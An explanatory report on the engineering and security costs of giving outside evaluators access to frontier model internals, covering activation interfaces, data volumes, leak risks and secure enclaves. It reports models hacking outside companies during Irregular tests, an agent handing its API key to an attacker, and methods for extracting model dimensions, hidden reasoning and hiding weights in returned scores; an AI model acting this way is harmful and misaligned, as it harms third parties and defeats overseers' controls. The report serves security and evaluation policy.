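Probes and steering both depend on activations, intermediate numbers that a commercial serving system normally discards almost as soon as it computes them. To give researchers access to them, a developer has to change how the model runs or run a second copy differently. Public tools for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show that this is possible even for models with about a trillion weights. Reading the activations is probably the easier part. Keeping the right versions of a model running for outsiders, with staff available when something breaks, seems to have caused more trouble in practice.

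### Why a serving system hides its activations

The largest models don't fit on one chip. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which needs about 1 TB of memory, or at least 13 chips with 80 GB each. Developers therefore split a model between chips, giving each chip either some of the layers or a slice of every layer. If each chip has a slice of every layer, some intermediate values are split between chips, and a tool that reads them has to collect and reassemble the pieces.

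A serving system also runs many requests at once, because processing them one at a time would waste most of a chip's capacity. Each pass mixes tokens from different customers, and the mix keeps changing. The activations for a researcher's prompt are therefore a few rows in a table that also holds activations from other customers' conversations. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes AISI's tool for reading activations, calls keeping track of these rows a core challenge. The tool looks up where each request begins and ends, and reads or changes only the researcher's rows.

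Some values never reach the chip's main memory. Moving numbers in and out of that memory is slow, so engineers fuse several operations into one and keep the intermediate results in a small, fast store. Attention scores are the main example. In a 100,000-token transcript, a single attention head (one of many attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel) produces about 5 billion scores, or 10 GB at two bytes each, and the standard fused routines never write them out. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that reading these scores would require changing the routines.

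Many engines also record the sequence of chip operations once and then replay it, which saves time but skips the ordinary program code between those operations. Researchers usually read activations with a hook, which is code of this kind that runs when the model reaches a chosen point, so hooks don't run during a replay. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) therefore has users of vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, turn the recording off. Finally, the engine overwrites each step's values during the next step because it needs the memory for other customers' requests.

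Developers make these choices to run models cheaply. Secrecy has little to do with it, since open-source engines are designed the same way. For example, the standard package of vLLM, an open-source engine, does not let anyone read or change a model's attention or activations, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in.

### Adding places to read and change values

Anthropic built a tool years ago to give its own researchers access to model internals. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool names points inside a model. A researcher attaches a short function to one of these points and runs text through the model. The function can save the values at that point or replace them with altered values, which the model uses for the rest of its computation. One process runs on each chip, and one of these processes takes the researcher's request and passes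 it to the others. The tool needed only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on infrastructure Anthropic already had. Anthropic soon used it for essentially all its interpretability work.

Garcon ran on servers that researchers started for themselves, where speed mattered less than flexibility. Reading activations at commercial speed is harder. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ordinary hooks reading seven points in each layer slowed generation by 34% to 60%. Their tool, DMI-Lib, cut the slowdown to between 0.4% and 6.8% by copying each value into a reserved area of the chip's memory and moving it out in the background. Building it took about 11,000 lines of code. On a live server, the vLLM Hook plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second.

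These figures come from the makers of a competing tool, who tested models with 4 to 14 billion weights, so they may not hold for a frontier model. DMI-Lib is also limited by the speed of the link between the chip and the rest of the computer, which software cannot change. When the researchers switched on all 325 reading points, including attention patterns, processing a prompt took roughly seven to eight times as long. With a small set of points, it took only 13% to 32% longer. An overloaded system must either slow the model down or drop data, and an evaluator would need to know which, because dropped data leaves gaps in the record.

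Tools for large models have improved quickly. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods as largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion weights on several chips, and presents a system that can both read and steer them. AISI's tool ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, in under four and a half minutes on 16 chips. In a separate test on a smaller model, reading one layer slowed generation by about 20%. AISI's tool covers only the residual stream, which is simpler to work with because chips that share a layer all end up with the same copy of it. The tool can read the stream from one chip, but it must change the copy on every chip to steer the model.

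Reading a value inside a model can slightly change the model's output, because the chip may have to write out and round a number that it would otherwise have kept in fast memory. Yu and colleagues found that most reading points in a small model left the output bit-for-bit identical, but some inside the attention calculation did not. A tiny difference can change the next token, and the text after it may then diverge. An evaluator should therefore check that the instrumented model behaves like the one customers use.

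At least one developer already runs some of this infrastructure outside the research lab, since OpenAI's monitoring of its agents begins with activation probes. Giving outside researchers access is a separate task, but a developer with such a system would already have part of what it needs.

### How much data one transcript produces

Suppose a model has 100 layers, with 16,384 values per layer for each token and 2 bytes per value. These round figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular developer's model.

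100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per token

3.3 MB × 100,000 tokens ≈ 330 GB per transcript

The text of that transcript takes up roughly 400 KB, at about four bytes per token. The activations take up about 330 GB, or about 800,000 times as much, with only one reading point per layer. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 44 minutes, and an evaluation with a thousand such transcripts would produce 330 TB. Recording seven points of the same width per layer would bring a single transcript to about 2.3 TB.

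Running a probe on the server avoids nearly all of this. The probe turns each token's 16,384 values at one layer into a single score. At four bytes per score, the scores for the whole transcript take up 400 KB, about as much as the text. The server can also train the probe, and training the simplest kind requires storing only two running averages.

Elhage and colleagues designed Garcon to limit how much data leaves the server. It saves only the activations a researcher asks for, and the researcher's code can summarise them on the server before anything is sent back. For instance, to find the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron, the server can run the model on millions of examples and keep only the top ten so far for each neuron. Sending back every activation would be orders of magnitude slower.

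Researchers who get only scores will find it hard to diagnose a probe that misfires on double negatives, for example. They also often don't know in advance which layer to read, and each new question means running the text again, which is tolerable only if the same checkpoint is still available. A sensible compromise would be to export raw activations in small amounts. In the example, 3.3 GB holds either one layer for the whole transcript or every layer for 1,000 tokens.

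### What each interface permits and costs

The table uses the same illustrative model and transcript. The figure for dictionary features, the kind a sparse autoencoder produces, assumes 100 active features per token at one layer and six bytes per feature.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | Data returned | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Run any analysis later, including ones nobody planned | 330 GB, or 3.3 GB for one layer | Reading points, storage, a fast connection |
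| Server-side probe | Score each token for one property | 400 KB | Reading points and a way to upload or train probes |
| Dictionary features | See which features are active | About 60 MB | A dictionary, trained and labelled for the model |
| Steering endpoint | Change activations and compare the answers | Text only | Points where values can be changed, on every chip involved |
| Gradients | Find what in the input or the model drives a chosen quantity | 3.3 GB for the input; as large as the model for the weights | A backward pass and much more memory |
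| Fine-tuning with a custom loss | Train the model towards a goal of the researcher's choosing | Training logs and text | A training job and a separate version of the model |

The first four can run on a modified serving engine, but gradients probably need a separate research server. To compute gradients, the system works backwards from the answer through every layer, using the intermediate values from the forward pass. A serving engine has already overwritten those values by then, so the research server must either keep them all or compute them again. Garcon could compute gradients using a loss function that the researcher supplied.

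Custom fine-tuning requires still more of the developer, because the researcher's own code has to run inside the training job. Bucknall and Trager's examples include adding terms to the loss that penalise chosen behaviours, and freezing parts of the model so that training doesn't change them. Ordinary fine-tuning on submitted examples is much easier to offer. It can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to existing systems that serve many adapters from one copy of a model.

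A dictionary is easy to query, but the developer has to train it, label thousands of features, and recheck the dictionary and its labels when the model changes. Researchers using it can see only what it happens to capture.

A developer with little engineering time would probably do best to start by offering ordinary fine-tuning and server-side probes. Fine-tuning was the most useful method in AISI's sandbagging contest, and probes return so little data that bandwidth is no reason to withhold them. Raw activations from every layer take the most resources to provide, and few of the published experiments needed them.

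### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public service that lets researchers experiment on the internals of large open-weight models without hosting them. Many groups lacked the chips or the engineering skill to run these experiments themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers. About 61% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, even though better open models existed.

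Researchers write an experiment in NNsight, an open-source extension of PyTorch, the software most of them already use. NNsight first turns the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations with links showing where each one takes a value from the model and where it puts one back. It then sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. One process at NDIF passes the graph to every chip that holds part of the model, and each chip carries out the operations on its own slice. NDIF then gathers the results and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. The service has run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, this way. Experiments can include gradients and training loops as well as simple readings.

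Because the graph contains a limited set of operations, many researchers can safely share one running copy of a model. Garcon, by contrast, accepts arbitrary code. Elhage and colleagues write that several users may share a Garcon server, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe and conclude that each user needs a separate copy of the model. If they are right, ten researchers working on the 530-billion-weight model would need at least 130 chips instead of 13. Sharing also saves time. In the tests, larger models took longer to load onto a researcher's own machines, while NDIF already had them loaded. Experiments on models of 3 billion weights or more also ran faster on NDIF.

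NDIF does not reach closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call it technically feasible for companies to adopt the approach while keeping their weights secret, and Garcon supports them to the extent that a closed developer had already built the basic mechanism. But several parts of NDIF work only because the models are public:

- A researcher's computer first downloads an outline of the model, without the weights. For a closed model, that outline would disclose the architecture. Anthropic keeps architecture off limits even to the METR team to which it has given employee-level access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
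- NDIF leaves the decision about who may use a model to the provider's settings on Hugging Face. A closed developer would need its own accounts, permissions and logs.
- Researchers may save any value they like, which matters little when anyone can download the weights. A closed developer would have to decide which values may leave, and in what quantity.
- NNsight works with PyTorch. A developer whose models run on other software would have to write its own version.

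Open weights also never change or disappear once somebody has a copy. With a closed model, the researcher depends on the developer to keep the relevant version running.

### Versions, capacity and documentation

Storing checkpoints takes fairly little space. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB, about as much as the activations from six of the example transcripts. Running a checkpoint ties up chips, though, and an evaluator may want several: an early checkpoint, the release candidate, and a version without refusals. The version without refusals may need its own training run. Bucknall and Trager propose keeping old versions running too, which would let researchers finish a project or repeat somebody else's but would tie up more chips.

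Separate capacity keeps the evaluator's experiments and customer traffic from slowing each other down. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few results for statistical significance. As a rough example, running 16 chips for four weeks takes 10,752 chip-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A frontier model might need several times as many chips, and a developer short of chips would also have to count the cost of postponed work. Even so, the hardware for one evaluation seems to cost little compared with what these companies spend on training.

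The evaluator also needs documentation that customers don't get, covering which model version is answering, whether a filter sits in front of it, what each reading point measures, and what changed since the last checkpoint. Researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager often couldn't explain what they had observed because they knew too little about a model's architecture or training. The list of reading points partly reveals the architecture, so a developer that wants to keep the architecture secret has to rename or withhold some of what an interpretability researcher needs.

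### Staff time and calendar time

METR's first arrangements with developers were informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* mentions some non-public access and compute credits, but no formal commitments. Anthropic later said that it had to provide "significant science and engineering support" to work with METR. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critical forum post, quotes this and notes that the company never explained why such support was needed.

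A commenter there, who apparently worked on METR's side, said Anthropic was overhauling its deployment system at the time, while the evaluators wanted a model that stayed up and answered quickly. Keeping it running with proper access controls during the overhaul was painful, and both organisations were growing so fast that the contact people kept changing. These problems have little to do with activations. This is one person's simplified recollection, but if it is right, much of the difficulty came from bad timing and could have eased once the systems settled down.

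More recent work still took a lot of staff time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then had to decide which of this information METR could publish. METR thanks the companies' staff for "substantial effort" on a process that had no established template. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. They also warn that the safeguards need experienced people, who may be busy with other work.

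No developer appears to have published the staff hours, chips or money needed to build an activation interface, prepare a reduced-mitigation model or support a single evaluation. Anthropic treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which may be part of the reason. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge a developer's claim that deeper access would be too burdensome, and the developer can't easily show that the claim is true.

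Calendar time is better documented. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. METR did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. These periods are all well short of the 20 business days in the European code of practice.

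Evaluators have too little time to lose two days to a broken interface, which is a good reason to build a permanent interface that works with each new checkpoint. Research on internals tends to take longer than running a set of prompts, because researchers have to train probes and validate them on the version under test. The blue team's 240 person-hours in AISI's sandbagging contest, for example, would be a week's work for six people.

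## What can leak through access

Developers also restrict access because they fear leaks. An interface that is useful to an evaluator would also be useful to a competitor or a criminal. Some losses would be permanent, because a company can't recall a copied model the way it can cancel a stolen password. Whoever holds the copy can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring, so the harm could reach people far outside the company. Even a small chance of such a leak might outweigh the benefit of anything a single evaluation is likely to find.

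How strong this argument is depends on what leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each type of access, in a project that Google supported. They call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The public evidence varies a lot between the five main losses:

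| Loss | What could expose it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training methods | Logits, activations, documents, staff | Width and last layer: demonstrated on production models. Training methods: argued for evaluators |
| Weights | Files given to researchers, a breached server, possibly raw activations | Happened with a model that Meta sent out as files. Recovery from activations: argued |
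| A competitor's copy | Raw reasoning, logits, outputs in bulk | Extraction of hidden reasoning: demonstrated on production models. Resulting copies: alleged |
| Hazardous capabilities and safeguard weaknesses | Reduced-mitigation models, test findings | Outsiders reportedly reached a restricted production model through a contractor. Misuse by an evaluator: argued |
| Customers' data | Activations from customers' conversations | Shown on open models, including a very small one |

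### Architecture and training methods

Developers of closed models often keep even basic dimensions secret. One of these is the width, which is how many numbers the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Anyone who can read enough logits can work it out, because the model's last step multiplies a fixed matrix W by a hidden vector h, the final activation:

z = W·h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each unit of width. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the width is two. Three prompts might then give these logits:

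| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider would see only the logits, not W or h. But each logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. For token D, for example, 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, with different multipliers, because any pair of numbers is some mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). However many prompts the outsider tries, only two columns are independent. Mathematicians call this number the rank. If Z holds all the logits and H all the hidden vectors, then

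Z = W·H, so rank(Z) ≤ width

With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals the width. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so an analyst looks for the point where the independent components suddenly become tiny.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used model outputs to find the widths of commercial models and, for some, to recover the whole last layer. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, their estimate was 2,047. The commercial services didn't return full logits, but some returned a few scores and let customers adjust others, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the widths of two of its models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for about $1 and $2. Recovering their last layers cost about $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost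 about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do so.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A research interface that returned full logits would undo that protection and make the calculation easier, because an attacker would not have to reconstruct the logits first. For the illustrative model in the previous section, with 16,384 values per layer, one long transcript would supply enough sets of logits, since slightly more than 16,384 would do.

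However, the attack recovers the last layer only up to an unknown transformation, because many different pairs of W and H produce the same logits. If the illustrative model had a trillion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would hold about 0.16% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but warned that later attacks might build on it.

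A researcher with raw activations can find the model's width by counting the numbers in each activation vector. The number of points where activations were recorded gives the number of layers, and a full set of attention patterns shows how many attention heads each layer has. Exporting all of this reveals the outline of the model's architecture, which would help a competitor estimate the model's size but not learn how to train such a model.

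Training methods are probably worth more, and they leak mainly through documents and people. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee charged in the US with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres, and a contractor that left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Neither case involved a safety evaluator, but an evaluator given the detailed dataset information that Charnock and colleagues class as comprehensive access would hold material that a competitor could copy.

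### The weights

The clearest example of weights leaking through research access is from 2023, when Meta sent the files for its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Structured access is meant to avoid handing over the files. Hurel and colleagues list no case in which weights leaked through an interface that kept them on the developer's server.

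It is less clear whether an outsider could reconstruct the weights from activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues write that white-box access might allow it, but the research they cite shows much less. According to Carlini and colleagues, one of the cited papers used gradients to copy a small, simple two-layer network, and another recovered a private last layer added to a public model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers from a model's outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks recovering weights and architecture among the most technically challenging attacks. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) offers some theory of how to recover attention weights from outputs, but the theory covers a simplified setting and has no immediate implications.

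Someone who can read raw activations is better placed to recover a model's weights than someone who sees only its outputs. Much of each layer's computation is multiplication by fixed matrices. Someone who recorded the numbers entering and leaving one of these multiplications for enough different tokens could in principle solve for the matrix with simultaneous equations. The residual stream alone reveals less, because several nonlinear steps separate one layer's reading from the next. Nobody appears to have published such a recovery from a frontier model, but the possibility is a good reason to treat raw values from every reading point more cautiously than probe scores.

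Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft from read access to internals as high. But their category covers reading both weights and activations, and the mechanisms they list are copying weights directly and stealing the architectural blueprint. The rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a researcher who can see only activations.

A more ordinary danger is that the weights could leak, because the machine computing the activations also stores them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for a very high level of protection, counts interpretability among the operations that need direct weight access. It would confine these operations to isolated networks with a limit on outgoing data. That limit would hinder anyone exporting activations, because a connection that could transfer the activations from several long transcripts could also transfer the weights.

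### A competitor's copy

A competitor can imitate a model without its weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs. Logits give the student more to learn from than text does, because they also cover the tokens the teacher didn't output.

Raw reasoning is valuable because it contains intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that trained several student models from the same pretrained model. Some learned from what customers normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. Others also got the teacher model's exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that students trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. The study concerned cyber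 capabilities, and OpenAI worries that a copy could learn a skill without the safeguards that limit its use. The study is directly relevant evidence for restricting access, although it comes from a company defending its own policy.

Outsiders have extracted hidden reasoning from production models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes tests from early July 2026 in which researchers got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. OpenAI also logged about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users over two days that month, and attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that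 the operators did not break encryption or directly access stored conversations.

It is harder to show that any of this produced a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that later allegations about OpenAI's flagship rely mostly on anonymous sources, and that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support them.

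Evaluators regularly request a model's raw reasoning, which is also the signal a competitor most wants. The access table by Charnock and colleagues lists raw reasoning under black-box access, so the "black-box" label is a poor guide to commercial sensitivity. OpenAI temporarily required AISI to process such reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, presumably to keep it away from competitors' systems.

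### Hazardous capabilities and safeguard weaknesses

A model with reduced safeguards would be useful to anyone who stole the evaluator's key. Charnock and colleagues also imagine a malicious evaluator using such a model to carry out a cyberattack, though they don't cite a real case. Test findings need protection as well. A transcript might contain details about a pathogen, and a list of prompts that defeat a filter remains useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the filter.

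Access to a hazardous production model has already leaked through a supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to only a small group of companies because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. Later that month, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company was investigating unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a contractor's employee was responsible and shared the access with others. The group guessed the model's online location from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as making websites, and Anthropic had found no compromise of its own systems.

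An evaluator can also accidentally let a model use its capabilities outside a test. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, has worked for several developers. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model access to the internet, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Willison (2026) also links to a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in a public repository. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Withholding activations wouldn't have prevented any of these break-ins, because the models needed only tools and a network connection.

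Hurel and colleagues rate write access to internals as the highest overall risk, because an adversary could tamper with a model's behaviour directly. That rating makes sense if customers might use the altered model. Tampering is much less of a concern when the researcher steers or fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, although the copy may be dangerous while it exists.

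### Customers' data

Activations can contain nearly everything in the text that produced them, even though they look anonymous. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a mathematical result that, under mild conditions, two different inputs to a standard language model never produce the same sequence of last-layer activations. A powerful enough method could therefore, in principle, recover the exact text. The paper's own method needs the model's weights, which an outside evaluator would not normally have.

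*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes an attacker who collects activations for known texts and trains another model to convert activations back into text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used a similar approach on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Its system, trained on 2.68 million examples, reconstructs the general meaning of a prompt from a single list of 2,048 numbers. The frontier models that outside evaluators want to study are closed and much larger, and neither paper's experiments establish how well the technique would work on them. But Anthropic's verbaliser already produces rough descriptions of a text from a frontier model's activations, so it would be unwise to assume that size offers protection.

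A developer should treat activations from a customer's conversation as carefully as the conversation itself, because the text may be recoverable from them. An evaluator who runs only invented test prompts can recover only those prompts. Customer data is at risk when researchers study real traffic, or when a bug in a shared serving system returns another customer's activations. Conversation logs expose customers more directly because they already contain the text.

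### Leaks through people and organisations

Much of what evaluators learn stays in their notes and memories. METR, for example, reports finding novel vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI (METR, 2026). An evaluator who knows how one company solved a problem could give another company different advice because of it, without intending to disclose anything. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk of passing on tacit knowledge. One existing precaution is a "clean team", Brundage and colleagues' term for a group that can see confidential information but has no part in its organisation's competitive decisions. It helps that METR doesn't sell a competing model, but its staff could later work for a company that does.

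An organisation that serves several developers is also an attractive target. In an August update, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either, but considers both near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents in an app on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the app with AI help, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The key gave access only to public models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first because heavy use and odd error messages were normal for it, and the key had no spending limit.

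In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public website, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data reachable. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

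The account of what the attackers reached comes from METR itself, although an outside security firm checked its findings on the first incident. The details are more worrying than the outcome. METR divides its data into four classes and reserves the strictest controls for hidden reasoning, keys to unsafeguarded models and confidential company information, but some sensitive outputs were still in the wrong database.

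### How much risk evaluators add

Supporters of wider access can reply that a developer already trusts many employees and contractors, so a few vetted evaluators add little. Suppose n employees each have a yearly probability p of causing a leak, and m evaluators each have a probability q. Then the expected number of leaks rises by the fraction

(m × q) / (n × p)

If a developer has 1,000 employees and adds ten evaluators, and each person is equally likely to cause a leak, the risk of a leak rises by 1%. But the comparison should include only employees with the same access as the evaluators. If only 50 employees can use the reduced-mitigation model, ten evaluators add 20% to the risk, and if each evaluator is ten times as likely as an employee to cause a leak, they add 200%. These numbers are invented, and there is no public data from which to work out the real ones.

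Some evidence suggests that developers are already exposed. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), outside researchers ran the operation and saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations. Together with the Mythos case, this supports the reply up to a point, since suppliers and office software were already giving outsiders a way in. But if Anthropic's account is right, it suggests that a breach of ordinary office systems need not reach a developer's most valuable assets. An evaluator who asks for access to those assets should be compared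 with the few employees who have it.

The formula also assumes that individual people cause leaks, but METR's problems came from a personal server and a misconfigured database. When an outside organisation stores a developer's sensitive material, the material can also leak through systems like these. An evaluator who works on the developer's own computers and takes nothing away adds far less risk.

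The reply is most convincing for weights, provided that evaluators never hold them or control the machines that store them. It is also fairly convincing for copying a model through its ordinary outputs, since thousands of fraudulent accounts can already collect those, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have been buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts. It is less convincing for an archive of raw reasoning, which outsiders are trying hard to obtain. It is least convincing for unrepaired safeguard weaknesses at several companies, because an evaluator like METR may know about weaknesses at two or more developers, while an employee normally knows about those at one.

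## Ways to give access without handing over the model

Most of these leaks begin when something such as a file, a key or an archive of transcripts leaves the developer's systems. A developer can reduce the risk by having researchers run their work on its own systems and by controlling what they take out. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly from the weakest protection for the model to the strongest.

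| Arrangement | What goes in | Where the computation runs | What comes out | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts, probes, steering directions | The developer's servers | Whatever the interface returns | The developer |
| Work on the developer's premises | The evaluator, with tests and code | The developer's machines | Notes and results that the developer clears | The developer, and to some extent the evaluator, who can watch and ask questions |
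| Isolated environment | A copy of the model, tests and code | Separate machines with no internet connection | Files that pass a review | Whoever runs the environment |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, encrypted tests, code that both sides approve | Memory that the machine's owner can't read | Results that both sides agreed to release | Both sides, using a report signed by the chip |

A developer can also combine them, for instance by putting an enclave inside an isolated environment.

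### Interfaces, premises and isolated machines

A research interface is the most convenient option, because researchers can send requests to the developer's servers from their own desks. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting each interface to a defined task, reviewing the pattern of queries and having credentials expire automatically. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen key. It is harder to stop a researcher from gradually collecting more than the developer meant to release, because each request can look reasonable on its own. Evaluators also have to accept that the developer can read every test question, and they have to take the developer's word for which model answered.

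Evaluators who work on the developer's premises don't need to keep keys or sensitive files anywhere else. Working closely with a developer has also been the usual way to get the deepest access. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that only evaluators with deep ties to a developer, such as those who work as its employees, tend to get access to frontier weights. But evaluators will still remember what they saw. The developer's machines can also record everything evaluators type, and evaluators may have to rebuild their tools on unfamiliar internal software.

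In an isolated environment, the model and the tests run on machines without an internet connection, and a reviewer inspects every file before it leaves. The reviewer can check a table of scores this way, but can't tell by looking whether several gigabytes of activations conceal part of the weights.

One option in *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping benchmarks private, is for a third party that both sides trust to run the machines. This host would keep the model secret and make sure that the developer couldn't train on the test questions. It would be an attractive target because it would hold one company's weights and another organisation's test questions. A simple mistake can also break the isolation, as happened when Irregular's misconfigured tests let models reach the internet.

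### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave greatly reduces the trust both sides must place in the host. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory and inspected it would find only scrambled data.

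The enclave also has to prove what software it is running. This proof is called attestation:

1. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
2. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the fingerprints, that number and a new public key. The random number shows that the report is fresh.
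3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with those of the software both sides agreed to run.
4. If everything matches, the evaluator uses the new public key to open an encrypted connection and sends the tests. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

A fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows which program produces it. Ideally, the software is public and builds identically every time, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so both sides have to trust the chipmaker for those, as they already do for the signature.

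Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the program was safe. An enclave running code that sent the weights to an outsider would still produce a valid report. Both sides therefore need to approve the code first, which is awkward when the developer's inference code and the evaluator's testing code both contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side redact its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers is allowed, for example, because it can't send anything over a network.

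Such a list doesn't fully solve the problem, because code with no network access can still hide information in the results it is allowed to return. For example, an evaluator's script could encode a few weights in the last decimal places of its scores, so the results need limits as well.

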